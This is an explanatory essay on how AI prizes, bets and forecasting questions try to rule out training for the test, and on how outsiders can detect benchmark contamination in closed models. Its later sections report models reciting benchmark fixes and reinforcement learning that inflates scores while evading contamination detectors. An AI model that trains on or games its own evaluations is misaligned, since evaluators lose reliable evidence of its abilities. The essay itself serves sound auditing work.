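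A programmer who knows Minecraft could still write that knowledge into the code, with rules such as "if you have wood, make planks". The 2019 organisers had to read the entries to find such rules. In 2020 they tried to make the rules impossible to write. They left the picture of the game recognisable but used a secret conversion to turn the player's inventory and available actions into lists of 64 numbers, so entrants couldn't tell which numbers meant wood or which meant "craft". The final round used a different conversion from the one entrants had practised with.

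Points doubled along most of the chain, and a run that reached its first stone pickaxe earned 67. The winners averaged 61.6 points in 2019 and 39.6 in 2020, the first year with the disguise. In 2021 a team from Tencent reached 77.0 under the same restrictions. None of these winners obtained a diamond in the final evaluation. In 2021 the organisers also ran an easier track, without the disguise or the retraining, where entrants could write rules by hand. A system on that track did obtain a diamond, so the restrictions evidently excluded something that helped.

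The rules didn't exclude all task-specific engineering. The 2020 winner, SEIHAI, divided the job into stages and trained separate agents to chop trees, make a wooden pickaxe, dig for stone and make a stone pickaxe, with a scheduler to switch between them. Tencent's system used a similar hierarchy. The organisers had disguised the controls, but the developers still knew that the game was Minecraft and how to get a diamond. In Chollet's terms, the developers already knew the task, though the signals were new to them. To hide the task as well, the organisers would have needed a held-out game.

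Retraining also becomes impractical for large models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4. A graphics chip of MineRL's day could do at most about 3 × 10¹⁸ in four days, so retraining a model like GPT-4 would take more than six million times as much computation. An organiser could still retrain a small model. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026. That is well above NVARC's winning score from the year before, but far below entries built on Qwen.

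### Charging for built-in knowledge

The Hutter Prize, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter founded in 2006, needs no retraining. Entrants compress a fixed file, which since 2020 has been a billion bytes of text from Wikipedia. Their score is the combined length of the compressed file and the program that restores it, and shorter is better. Entrants may build in any knowledge, but every byte of it counts toward the score. In September 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set a record of 110.8 million bytes, or 11.1% of the original.

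Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2023 that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, could compress the same text to 8.3% of its length, much better than the record. But the prize also counts the size of the model, and Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 billion bytes, so the total would be about 140 times the length of the original.

The Hutter Prize comes closer than any other prize to dividing by priors, as Chollet's formula does. Its advantage is that the organiser only needs to measure the length of a program, and doesn't need to know where its contents came from. The test file can even be public, because any part that a program memorises adds to its length. The weakness is that, unlike Chollet's formula, the prize counts all knowledge in full, whether or not it helps with the task, so any large general-purpose model loses. Kaggle's hardware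 limits size much less strictly, since the four chips have 96 billion bytes of memory in total.

### The systems that can't enter

The organiser can enforce most of these rules only with a copy of the system or the code that trained it, which the companies with the strongest models won't provide. ARC Prize's 2026 prizes totalled $2 million, a large sum for a student or a small lab but not enough to persuade OpenAI to publish its weights. The organiser can therefore verify compliance by entrants who accept the rules, but learns nothing directly about the closed models that most people had in mind when they chose the milestone.

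How much this matters depends on how far the permitted entries lag behind frontier models. On ARC-AGI-2, NVARC scored 24% in late 2025, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Pro, and a year later Chen scored 91.25%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs scored 72.56%, above the 62.7% that ARC Prize recorded for Astra with the Standard harness. These scores come from different private sets, however, and Tufa Labs could build its own harness while OpenAI could not. ARC Prize verifies the program in its competition but allows engineering for the test, whereas on its leaderboard it bans such engineering but can't verify how the models were trained.

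The gap is wider in mathematics. After the second olympiad contest on Kaggle, its organisers had OpenAI test a preview of o3 on the 50 problems behind the public leaderboard, and it solved 47. NemoSkills had won the prize by solving 34 of a different 50 problems. Hardware explained part of that gap, and the organisers offered more powerful chips in their third contest, which allowed entrants to use larger open models.

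A prize with Kaggle's rules would have greatly understated what AI could do on research problems. First Proof (2026), a project in which mathematicians test AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October. GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself, and an academic team's harness built on Astra solved nine. The only system built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, solved none, so the prize would have recorded a score of zero. The lag may have been small on ARC partly because entrants could engineer for a narrow, familiar format, but one contest with a single open-weight entrant is too little evidence to establish that.

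First Proof also shows that some rules can be applied to closed models. It ran all the tests between 2 and 5 October, allowed each system 24 hours and no human help, and had thirty experts grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. It then published the logs and costs. A company has little chance to train for a problem it first receives during those four days, so fresh problems and a short testing window can limit task-specific training without access to the model's weights. These rules can't reveal how much similar research mathematics the company had already trained on.

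## How do bets and forecasting questions word the condition, and can it be settled?

People who bet on AI milestones usually have no test to run and no entrants bound by their rules. They write down in advance what will count, wait for a company to announce something, and decide from public information. The written terms are called resolution criteria, and a question "resolves" when somebody rules on the outcome. A clause against task-specific engineering therefore works only if somebody can find out, perhaps years later, whether a company that had never heard of the bet complied with it.

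### Fewer than ten SAT exams

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) required a single system to do four things. It had to pass a Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it was a person, and score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. It had to reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. It also had to learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. By September 2025, 1,675 people had made forecasts, and their median date was April 2027.

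The SAT clause restricted contamination and the closest kind of practice, but it did not restrict most training on the test task. The exam then had 58 mathematics questions, so nine exams contained 522. But the terms allowed any other mathematics problems that were "arguably distinct from SAT exams", so a developer could have trained a model on the 600,000 mathematics examples that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used and still complied.

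In 2020 a researcher might still have assembled a training set by hand and counted the exams in it. That stopped being realistic once developers trained on much of the web, where old exams and preparation sites are easy to find. Forecasters complained that frontier models had almost certainly seen more than nine exams and that the labs were reluctant to reveal their data. On Manifold, where people trade mostly play money, one trader on the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* predicted that nobody would remove SAT questions from a training run just to satisfy Metaculus. Even a cooperative developer would have had trouble counting, because the terms didn't specify how to count half an exam or three questions in a forum post.

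Metaculus had removed the limit from the terms by March 2026, but it is unclear when or why. One critic who reviewed the terms after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 complained that they did not bar training for the listed tasks, so the limit may already have been gone, unless the critic overlooked it. Removing it made the question easier to settle but changed what people had been forecasting. Around the end of 2023, one forecaster had written of being "very upset" at the idea of losing a long-timeline forecast that way.

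While the clause stood, a careful forecaster had to predict how judges would rule as well as how the technology would progress. Suppose someone thought there was a 90% chance that a system would have the required abilities by 2027, but only a 20% chance that judges would then accept its training data. Their forecast should have been 18%. A forecaster with the same beliefs who ignored the clause would have said 90%, and the published median combined both kinds of forecast.

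The other two safeguards also have gaps. The system had to be "unified", which meant it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game. This requirement was meant to exclude a combination of four specialised programs. But a developer could fine-tune one language model on all four tasks, and it would be as unified as any other language model.

The 100-hour limit was demanding for programs that learned each game from scratch, but a language model may have read walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge or practised on similar games. If GPT-6 Astra explored all 24 rooms in an afternoon, a log could confirm how long that attempt took but not how much Astra had learned about the game beforehand. The terms don't make clear whether that earlier learning would matter.

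Metaculus's companion question on general AI, whose rule a Manifold question copies, can be resolved by a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement by its developers", or, in a dispute, a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. A vote will always produce an answer, but the experts can't see the training data. The developers can, but they have the most reason to say the condition was met.

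The creator of the "weak AGI" question on Manifold dropped its detailed terms and promised to resolve it by the majority view of industry experts. The creator also admitted to betting "no", but would still decide what the experts thought.

### Games the system has not played

*Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) lists tasks that AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wrote for a 2016 survey of AI experts. One task is to outperform professional testers on every Atari game with "no game-specific knowledge". Another is to beat human novices on half of the games after 20 minutes of play, under the same restriction. A third is to defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. AlphaGo had probably played about 100 million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000, so the task allows about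 2,000 times fewer games than AlphaGo played.

A developer can count Go games from its own logs, but it has no comparable way to measure "no game-specific knowledge." For a program that learned only from the screen and the score, anyone with the code could check that nobody had added advice about a particular game. That check isn't enough for a modern language model, which has already learned about Atari games from the web. The vague wording did little harm in a survey, because nobody had to pay out and the experts could imagine that the developers had complied.

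In Manifold's *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game...*, traders bet on whether AI would master an unfamiliar type of game before 2026, and they had to consider whether a system would comply with that condition. The question came from a remark by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who imagined training a system on platform and adventure games and then showing it its first shooter. The system had to reach human level after an hour with the new type of game. Traders put the chance at 39% in April 2025 and at 26% in July in a later copy of the question.

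If it was unclear whether the model played at human level, the creator would ask three people who knew the game. Anyone can judge skill by watching, but the terms gave no way to find out whether the model had trained on such games, which only the developer would know. The creator also confirmed that one new type of game was enough, so a model that mastered *Civilization* but got stuck on *StarCraft* would count. This makes the missing check on training a bigger problem, because a model that does well on only one new type of game is probably doing well where its training happened to help.

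Drawing the game at random removes that choice. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games...*, which traders put at 47% in April 2026. The system has to match an amateur who is also new to the game, succeed on more than half the games, and take no more than about ten times as long as the amateur to improve. Its programmers get "days, not months" to connect it. The condition limits game-specific harnesses quite well, and outsiders can check it if the draw is public and dated. It doesn't limit earlier training, since a lab may have trained on thousands of games, including the ones drawn.

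A proposal by the games researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues has this problem in an extreme form. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they want a model to win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store in roughly the time a human would take, without having trained on any of them. Popular games have the most guides, videos and forum posts, so they are the hardest to keep out of a training set.

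Cotra chose differently when making forecasts for 2026, which Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews. One forecast was about winning *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice, and it assumed that the AI had not been pretrained on guides to the game. Cotra chose the sequel because a model could have memorised much more about the original. Another forecast was that an AI would play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special fine-tuning and a harness that gave no more help than the one in Claude Plays Pokémon. This wording is easier to apply than "generic harness", which could mean almost anything, because people can compare a new harness with one they already know.

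In August, Cotra judged that AI had met the Pokémon forecast. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps, and Claude Fable had finished FireRed in about 50 hours. The review contains no evidence about fine-tuning. Cotra also delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, one of which was Fable. The *Slay the Spire* forecast was still unmet. Agents with a highly specialised harness had won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest setting and none of 21 runs two difficulty levels higher. Cotra could reach that verdict without seeing any training data, because a system that fails with extra help would presumably fail without it, so an unverifiable clause causes trouble only when a system succeeds.

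### A date instead of a promise

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano recorded a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI. They forecast whether an AI made before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win gold under contest time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Since both thought it unlikely, a success would favour Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by only about two to one.

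Yudkowsky rejected the IMO Grand Challenge's rule that the AI be open source, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle". He wanted to forecast whether the capability existed. This left two versions of the deadline. He had written of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while the bet's definition required an AI built before the olympiad.

The difference mattered in early 2025 to traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad...*, a question about the bet. One trader wanted to test new OpenAI models on the 2024 problems and count a gold if OpenAI confirmed that the models had not seen them. Others replied that a model built after the 2024 olympiad could have the answers in its training data. Christiano settled the argument by saying he would now judge only by the 2025 olympiad and an AI built before it. In a later Manifold comment, he called this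 "a much more precise statement than the alternative".

It is also much easier to check. The problems stay secret until the exam, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level results within a week of it, which left little time to train on the answers. A related Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?*, explicitly required results from within a month of the contest. An AI finished in June but announced in December would miss that deadline. Christiano's wording would allow it, but people would have to take the developer's word for when it was built. On 9 December, Manifold resolved its market on the bet.

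The evidence for the two golds was uneven. Olympiad coordinators had graded and certified Google DeepMind's result, according to a statement by its chief executive quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI had not joined the olympiad's own testing, so a commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* doubted that its medal was legitimate. Since the proofs were public, the doubt has to be about whether the model worked alone and within the time limit. The time limit mattered because Google DeepMind's systems had taken up to three days on some problems the year before.

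The bet ignored how either company had prepared its model. OpenAI said its model was not built specifically for the olympiad, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* considers the most impressive thing about the result, but outsiders couldn't check that claim. A fresh exam can also be uninformative by bad luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems both systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far beyond anything AI had solved.

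Requiring an AI to be open source gives outsiders more to inspect, but it also changes the event being forecast. Before the 2025 IMO, Manifold traders noticed that their market stood at 70% while real-money markets stood at 30%, and one suggested that the real-money markets required an open-source AI. If so, most of the gap may have been about how companies release their models. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet that dropped the same requirement from a Metaculus question. The two bettors agreed on a named person to settle disputes.

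### Conceding early

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* spells out in the most detail what would count. In April 2022 they offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven events would happen by 2026 or, at different odds, by 2030. The events were high scores on the tests MMLU, MATH and APPS, an olympiad gold, a very large training run, a dishwashing robot and a reliable self-driving Tesla.

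They excluded any benchmark result that involved cheating, including cases where "some of the test examples were included in the training set". Taken literally, this could exclude almost every language model, because the test questions are public and any large collection of web text will contain some of them. For the olympiad, they instead required it to be "clear" that the problems were not in the training set. So if a developer reveals nothing about its training data, a benchmark result stands unless someone shows that contamination happened, but an olympiad result fails unless someone shows that it didn't.

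The robot clause relied on the developer in another way, because in a dispute the two bettors would email the first author of the paper or video to ask whether the robot met the terms. The terms ruled out robots following a pre-programmed plan for one arrangement of dishes and required tests from natural starting positions. A video can show many arrangements of dishes, so the bettors would have had at least some visible evidence as well as the developer's opinion.

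The drafting didn't decide the bet, because Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both long before the first deadline. When Barnett conceded, it wasn't clear that any of the conditions had been met. One required an average above 80% on every MMLU subject, and people were unsure whether OpenAI had published GPT-4's results by subject. Barnett expected to lose anyway and thought that winning would probably take a technicality, which wouldn't be interesting. Conceding for those reasons is an honourable way to settle a $1,000 bet between people who want to be seen as fair, but it would be unwise to count on it with a million dollars at stake.

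### A budget and a panel

A bet from December 2024 permits some task-specific engineering, with odds meant to account for it. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks, including understanding a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing a Pulitzer-quality book. Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. He risks $20,000 to win $2,000 for charity, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

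The bet doesn't require a single unmodified model to complete all ten tasks. The bettors allow some tailoring, since people also prepare before writing a screenplay, as long as it takes modest resources. They suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Using the full allowance on all ten tasks would take about $10 million and two years of one person's time. The judges may also decide how general the systems are.

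An outside team that adapts an existing model could prove its spending with bills and timesheets. A lab's spending is harder to define. If a company has already spent $100 million training its main model on legal work, adapting that model to write a brief may cost almost nothing. The bet has no rule on whether the earlier $100 million counts. If that money doesn't count, the limit constrains outsiders far more than the companies with the most opportunity to prepare.

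The judges' wide discretion could help with such cases. They can consult anyone, take months, and accept that a task is feasible even if nobody has built a system for it. This answers Yudkowsky's worry about real-world obstacles, but it means the bettors can't know in advance what the wording will require. The bettors have already revised one task, converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, after a mathematician raised concerns. Success now means converting the proofs in 20 papers out of 20. A system with a 95% chance of success on each paper would have only a 36% chance of converting all 20.

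### One score and several verdicts

Small differences in wording can decide how a question resolves even when everyone agrees about what happened. In July 2024, Metaculus opened *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%...*, a question about ARC-AGI. Only four forecasters answered, and their median was 2026. The question resolved on 20 December 2024, the day ARC Prize announced that o3 had scored 87.5%.

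*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contest's grand prize, which had the same threshold, stayed unclaimed because no entry came close on the private set that year. ARC Prize said it would keep the prize open until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution scoring 85%, but o3 was expensive and not open-source.

A third contract accepted closed models but still resolved "no" for 2024. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had created Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set...* with a cost limit of roughly $10,000, and o3's high-scoring run cost well over that. Greenblatt also excluded solutions that looked "heavily overfit" judging by their semi-private scores. That standard is vague, but the scores used to judge it are published. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC puzzles, but this did not decide how any of the three contracts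 resolved.

Organisers can also change the test a question refers to. The creator of Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* promised to keep the bar at 85% even if the prize's rules changed. ARC Prize then moved the contest to ARC-AGI-2, a much harder test, so a score of 85% no longer meant the same thing. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* counted only the prize's winning score. It resolved "no" in December 2025 because NVARC's winning entry fell well short, although Poetiq's harness had passed 50% on the semi-private set with a commercial model.

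A Manifold question that stood at 45% in June asks whether ARC Prize will award "any portion" of a $1 million grand prize for ARC-AGI-2 before 2027. After the 2026 results, whoever resolves it faces a similar problem and must decide whether the $150,000 shared by the four teams above 85% counts as part of that prize.

### Who could check each clause

Precise wording is a poor guide to whether a clause can be settled. "Fewer than ten SAT exams" sets an exact limit, but nobody outside the company can count the exams. "Days, not months" is loose, yet fairly easy to judge.

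| Clause | Who could check it | From what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | The developer, at best | A search of all the training data |
| No game-specific knowledge | The developer; for a small system trained from nothing, anyone who retrains it | Training data and code |
| A type of game the AI has not played | The developer | A list of all training games |
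| Under 100 hours of play | Whoever runs the attempt, but only for that attempt | A log of the play |
| Built before the olympiad | Almost anyone, if the result comes quickly | Dates of the exam and the announcement |
| Open source before the first day | Anyone | A dated public release |
| A harness no more helpful than a known one | Anyone who can read both | The two harnesses |
| $1 million and ten person-weeks | Judges, if the team cooperates | Bills and timesheets |
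| A run costing about $10,000 | The test's organiser | The bill, if the model has a price |

Outsiders can settle whether a clause has been met if it concerns the test, the attempt or a public date. For clauses about what the model learned earlier, they have to rely on the developer, who may be unable or unwilling to answer. Whether the developer could prove its answer is a separate technical problem.

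### Rewriting the SAT clause

The drafters of the SAT clause presumably wanted a good score to reflect mathematical ability and not familiarity with the exam. A clause about the exam itself, instead of the training data, could achieve part of that:

> An examiner with no ties to the developer writes a new mathematics exam that follows the SAT's published specification. Nobody else sees the exam until the model and at least 1,000 students take it on the same day. The developer gets one attempt, within the students' time limit. The model passes if it outscores 75% of the students. If the examiner cannot confirm these conditions, the attempt does not count.

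The examiner can settle every part of this from the sealed exam, the attendance records and the log of the session. It doesn't matter what the developer has trained on or when, because no training set could have contained these questions. The final sentence specifies what happens when evidence is missing, so a panel has less to argue about.

The biggest loss under the new wording is the limit on practice. A developer that trained on thousands of SAT papers broke the old rule, even if nobody could prove it, but the new rule allows training on every SAT ever printed and a million imitations. In the invented example from the beginning, a pass raised the observer's estimate to 67% if no developer targeted the test and to 25% if all of them did. Suppose that fresh questions cut the pass rate of narrow systems from 60% to 40%, because memorised answers no longer help but practice does. Everyone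 can then agree on whether a model passed, but a pass raises the estimate to only 33%, about half of what it would be under the original rule if everyone had obeyed it.

Under the new clause, the official date could also fall months or years after the first capable system appears, because somebody has to pay for the exam and recruit the students. A single exam of 58 questions is also noisy. A model that averages 80% on such questions will often score 5 percentage points higher or lower, which could decide the result near the threshold.

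If Metaculus changed the wording of the existing question, people who had already made forecasts would have a fair complaint. It would be better to open the new version as a separate question and leave the old one running. The difference between the two forecasts would then show how much the clause matters to forecasters.

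## Can outsiders detect that a closed model was trained for the test?

Outsiders can't count the SAT exams in a closed model's training data, but they can query the model and look for traces of a test in its behaviour. Researchers have several methods for doing this. Most look for contamination, meaning that the model was trained on the test's own text, because training on a particular text leaves clearer traces than practising a general kind of task.

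| Method | What the tester needs | What a positive result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Canary strings | Ordinary chat access | The model trained on some text that contained the marker |
| Recitation of test items | Ordinary chat access | The model trained on those items or their source |
| Ordering test | The model's probabilities for text the tester supplies | The model trained on a copy of the test file |
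| Membership inference | Usually the same probabilities, plus similar text known to be unseen | The test text is unusually probable for this model |
| Comparison of repeated answers | Many full answers to each question, plus unseen questions | The model probably practised on the question or a close variant |
| Rewritten twin of the test | Ordinary access and a new set of matched questions | The score on the old test is too high |

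### Canary strings

In 2022 BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, included a "canary string" in its files, a unique string of hexadecimal digits that developers could use to find and delete any document containing it. Many later benchmarks included the same string in their own files.

A model can't guess a long random string, so a model that reproduces one must have trained on at least one document containing it. *Reasons to care about canary strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as models that can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from this that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

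A model that can reproduce the canary string hasn't necessarily trained on the benchmark questions, since the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation. Google filters its training data by searching for benchmark questions, not for the string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defends this as the stronger filter because it also catches questions copied without the string, though the commenter would prefer to use both. Gemini could therefore know the string and have seen few of the questions. Failure to reproduce the string is even weaker evidence, because a model may have trained on copies that lacked it.

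*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to detect exposure to a benchmark with a known limit on the chance of a false positive. The benchmark's author draws one marker at random from a list of 1,000, publishes it with the test, and keeps the other 999 secret. If a model was never exposed to the published marker, the chance that it assigns that marker a higher probability than any of the others is at most 1 in 1,000. The author has to do this before publishing the test, so the method can't help with tests that are already online.

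### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Reciting the test itself is better evidence than reciting a marker. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models could recite the test. OpenAI had become suspicious when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's description, the original human fix and the hidden tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged how much task-specific detail each reply contained. GPT-5's questions could have given away the answer, so OpenAI also checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

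OpenAI found very strong evidence of exposure to the test in two competitors' closed models without seeing their training data. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one fix word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the problem and the exact code change.

A model's memory of the fixes is much weaker evidence of cheating, because the tasks come from 12 public software projects, and a model that trained on those projects' histories could learn the fixes even if nobody had copied the benchmark. OpenAI also didn't publish how many tasks each model remembered, so we can't work out how much contamination had raised the best score at the time, 80.9%.

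The same questioning had found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, the short-lived replacement, and no model reproduced a complete fix verbatim. OpenAI gave up on that benchmark too because of its broken tasks. It named no successor, but called for experienced software developers to write new, purpose-built benchmarks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the old benchmark "Flawed".

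### Does the model know the order of the questions?

A model may have been trained on a test without being able to recite it. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to detect such training. A benchmark is usually a file with its questions in a fixed order. If its creators shuffled the questions before publishing them, a model that was not trained on the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other.

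Suppose the file contains five questions, which can appear in 120 orders. The tester obtains the model's probability for the whole text in each order and ranks the orders from most to least probable. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 120 chance (0.8%) of coming first. A first-place ranking is therefore evidence that the model was trained on the file. How easy or familiar the questions are doesn't affect the test, because all 120 versions contain the same questions.

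A file of 1,000 questions has too many possible orders to try them all, so the tester can split it into 50 groups of 20 and compare each group's published order with one random shuffle. If the model has not seen the file, the published order has a 50% chance of scoring higher in each comparison. The probability that it would score higher in at least 40 of the 50 by chance is about 1 in 84,000. Oren and colleagues use a more sensitive version that averages many shuffles per group and takes into account the size of the differences.

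To check the method, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions or fewer. For every set that appeared at least ten times in the training data, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was below 1 in 10 billion. The method detected none of the three sets that appeared only once, and further trials showed that detection became possible at around four copies.

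They also tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The most suspicious result, for Mistral on a set of science questions, would occur by luck once in 1,000 tests. Among about 30 tests, at least one result that extreme would occur by luck about 3% of the time.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to chat versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral and flagged several multilingual benchmarks. One was XQuAD, which has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, even a model that was never trained on it might assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues warn that nobody can be sure an existing file's order is random without knowing how the file was made.

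The ordering test detects only copies of the file. It misses paraphrased questions and questions that enter the training data one at a time, for example through forum posts. The tester also needs the model's probabilities for supplied text, which many closed services hide.

### Is the text suspiciously probable?

Membership inference is a way to test whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest version measures the probability the model assigns to the text, because pretraining raises the probability of everything in the training data. But a simple or conventional sentence is probable even if the model never trained on it, so the tester needs to know what probability the same model would have assigned without training on the text.

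Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that outsiders can't find out how a large commercial model would behave if it hadn't been trained on a given text, since they would have to retrain it without that text. Outsiders therefore can't put a limit on the false-positive rate, which is how often a test would wrongly indicate that a developer had trained on the text. Testers often use newer text for comparison because the model can't have seen it, but newer text mentions different people and events, and the model may assign it a lower probability for that reason alone.

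Developers accused of training on the test can also reasonably reply that membership tests often flag texts that merely resemble something in the training data, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) explain in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. For a benchmark of school mathematics, such a test could flag any model trained on ordinary textbooks.

Combining weak signals from many questions helps only if the comparison questions closely match the test questions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tried one such method, LLM Dataset Inference, on models whose training data are public. The method was right in 28 of 32 cases when seen and unseen texts came from the same source.

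They then tried the method on OLMo 2, comparing each benchmark's training questions with its test questions. It correctly detected that all three sizes of the model had trained on GSM8K's training questions. But it also flagged the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, for all three sizes, although OLMo 2 had trained on neither, so it produced six false positives and three correct detections. A benchmark's training and test questions apparently differ enough in style or difficulty to cause these errors.

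Across three methods and 25 models, only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. Zarzecki and colleagues also tested Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, whose developers publish the weights but not all the training data. They found signs of exposure in most of these models but consider this evidence only suggestive, because nobody outside the companies can check whether the models were exposed.

### When does "no evidence" mean anything?

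A negative result may just mean that the tester had too few questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for how many are necessary. To have an 80% chance of detecting contamination, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about

n = (2.49 / (α · e))²

questions. Here α is the share of the test that the model has seen, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations of the unseen ones.

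If e is 0.5, about 25 questions are enough when the model has seen the whole test, but about 2,500 are needed when it has seen a tenth of the test. With the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a tester could expect to detect contamination only if it affected at least 22% of them. These figures are only a guide, because the formula's recommended sample sizes failed in all nine cases when tried directly, and Shihab and colleagues had to simulate each test to get reliable sample sizes. Estimating e also requires questions that the model has definitely seen and others that it definitely hasn't, which an outsider rarely has for a closed model.

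Shihab and colleagues also deliberately contaminated a small model and found that exact copies left the strongest traces, followed by paraphrases.

### What reinforcement learning leaves behind

Most of these methods rely on training having made a text more probable. Reinforcement learning rewards solutions that the model writes itself, so it never directly raises the probability of the question or of a published solution.

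*From Representation to Readout* (2026) shows how training on test problems can raise scores while leaving little for probability-based methods to detect. After reinforcement learning on part of MATH-500, Qwen2-7B solved 17.0% of the problems it had trained on and 8.8% of the others. Before the training, the gap was less than one percentage point. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that existing detectors can perform near chance on reasoning models even when training on test items has inflated the scores.

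Researchers compare detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen question the model saw in training as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that older methods scored close to 0.5 and proposed a new one, Self-Critique.

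Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's behaviour to a few successful routes, and Self-Critique relies on this. The tester has the model solve a problem, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. At each step of both solutions, the tester measures how uncertain the model was about the next token. If the pattern of uncertainty is very similar in both, the model has probably stuck to a route that training rewarded. The method averaged an AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another. It needs only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step, which some services provide.

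In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) sample 32 solutions to each problem and measure how many edits it takes to turn one into another. Unusually similar solutions suggest that the model was trained on the problem. The method doesn't need the model's probabilities. Its average AUC over eight models was 0.70, compared with 0.51 for Self-Critique on the same models. Paraphrasing the questions lowered the AUC on one model only from 0.72 to 0.71.

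This is the most promising method for closed models, but it has weaknesses. Solutions to unseen problems also become more alike during training, so a tester needs comparison problems to know how much similarity is suspicious. In one experiment, the count of repeated reasoning fragments rose from 856 to 4,673 for seen problems and from 840 to 3,476 for unseen ones. For the four publicly released models, the seen and unseen problems came from different collections, so some of the method's measured success may reflect differences between the problems. Most of the repetition occurs in the model's reasoning, and closed services may show only a summary of it.

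*LaRA* (2026) looks for traces in the model's internal layers instead. That requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

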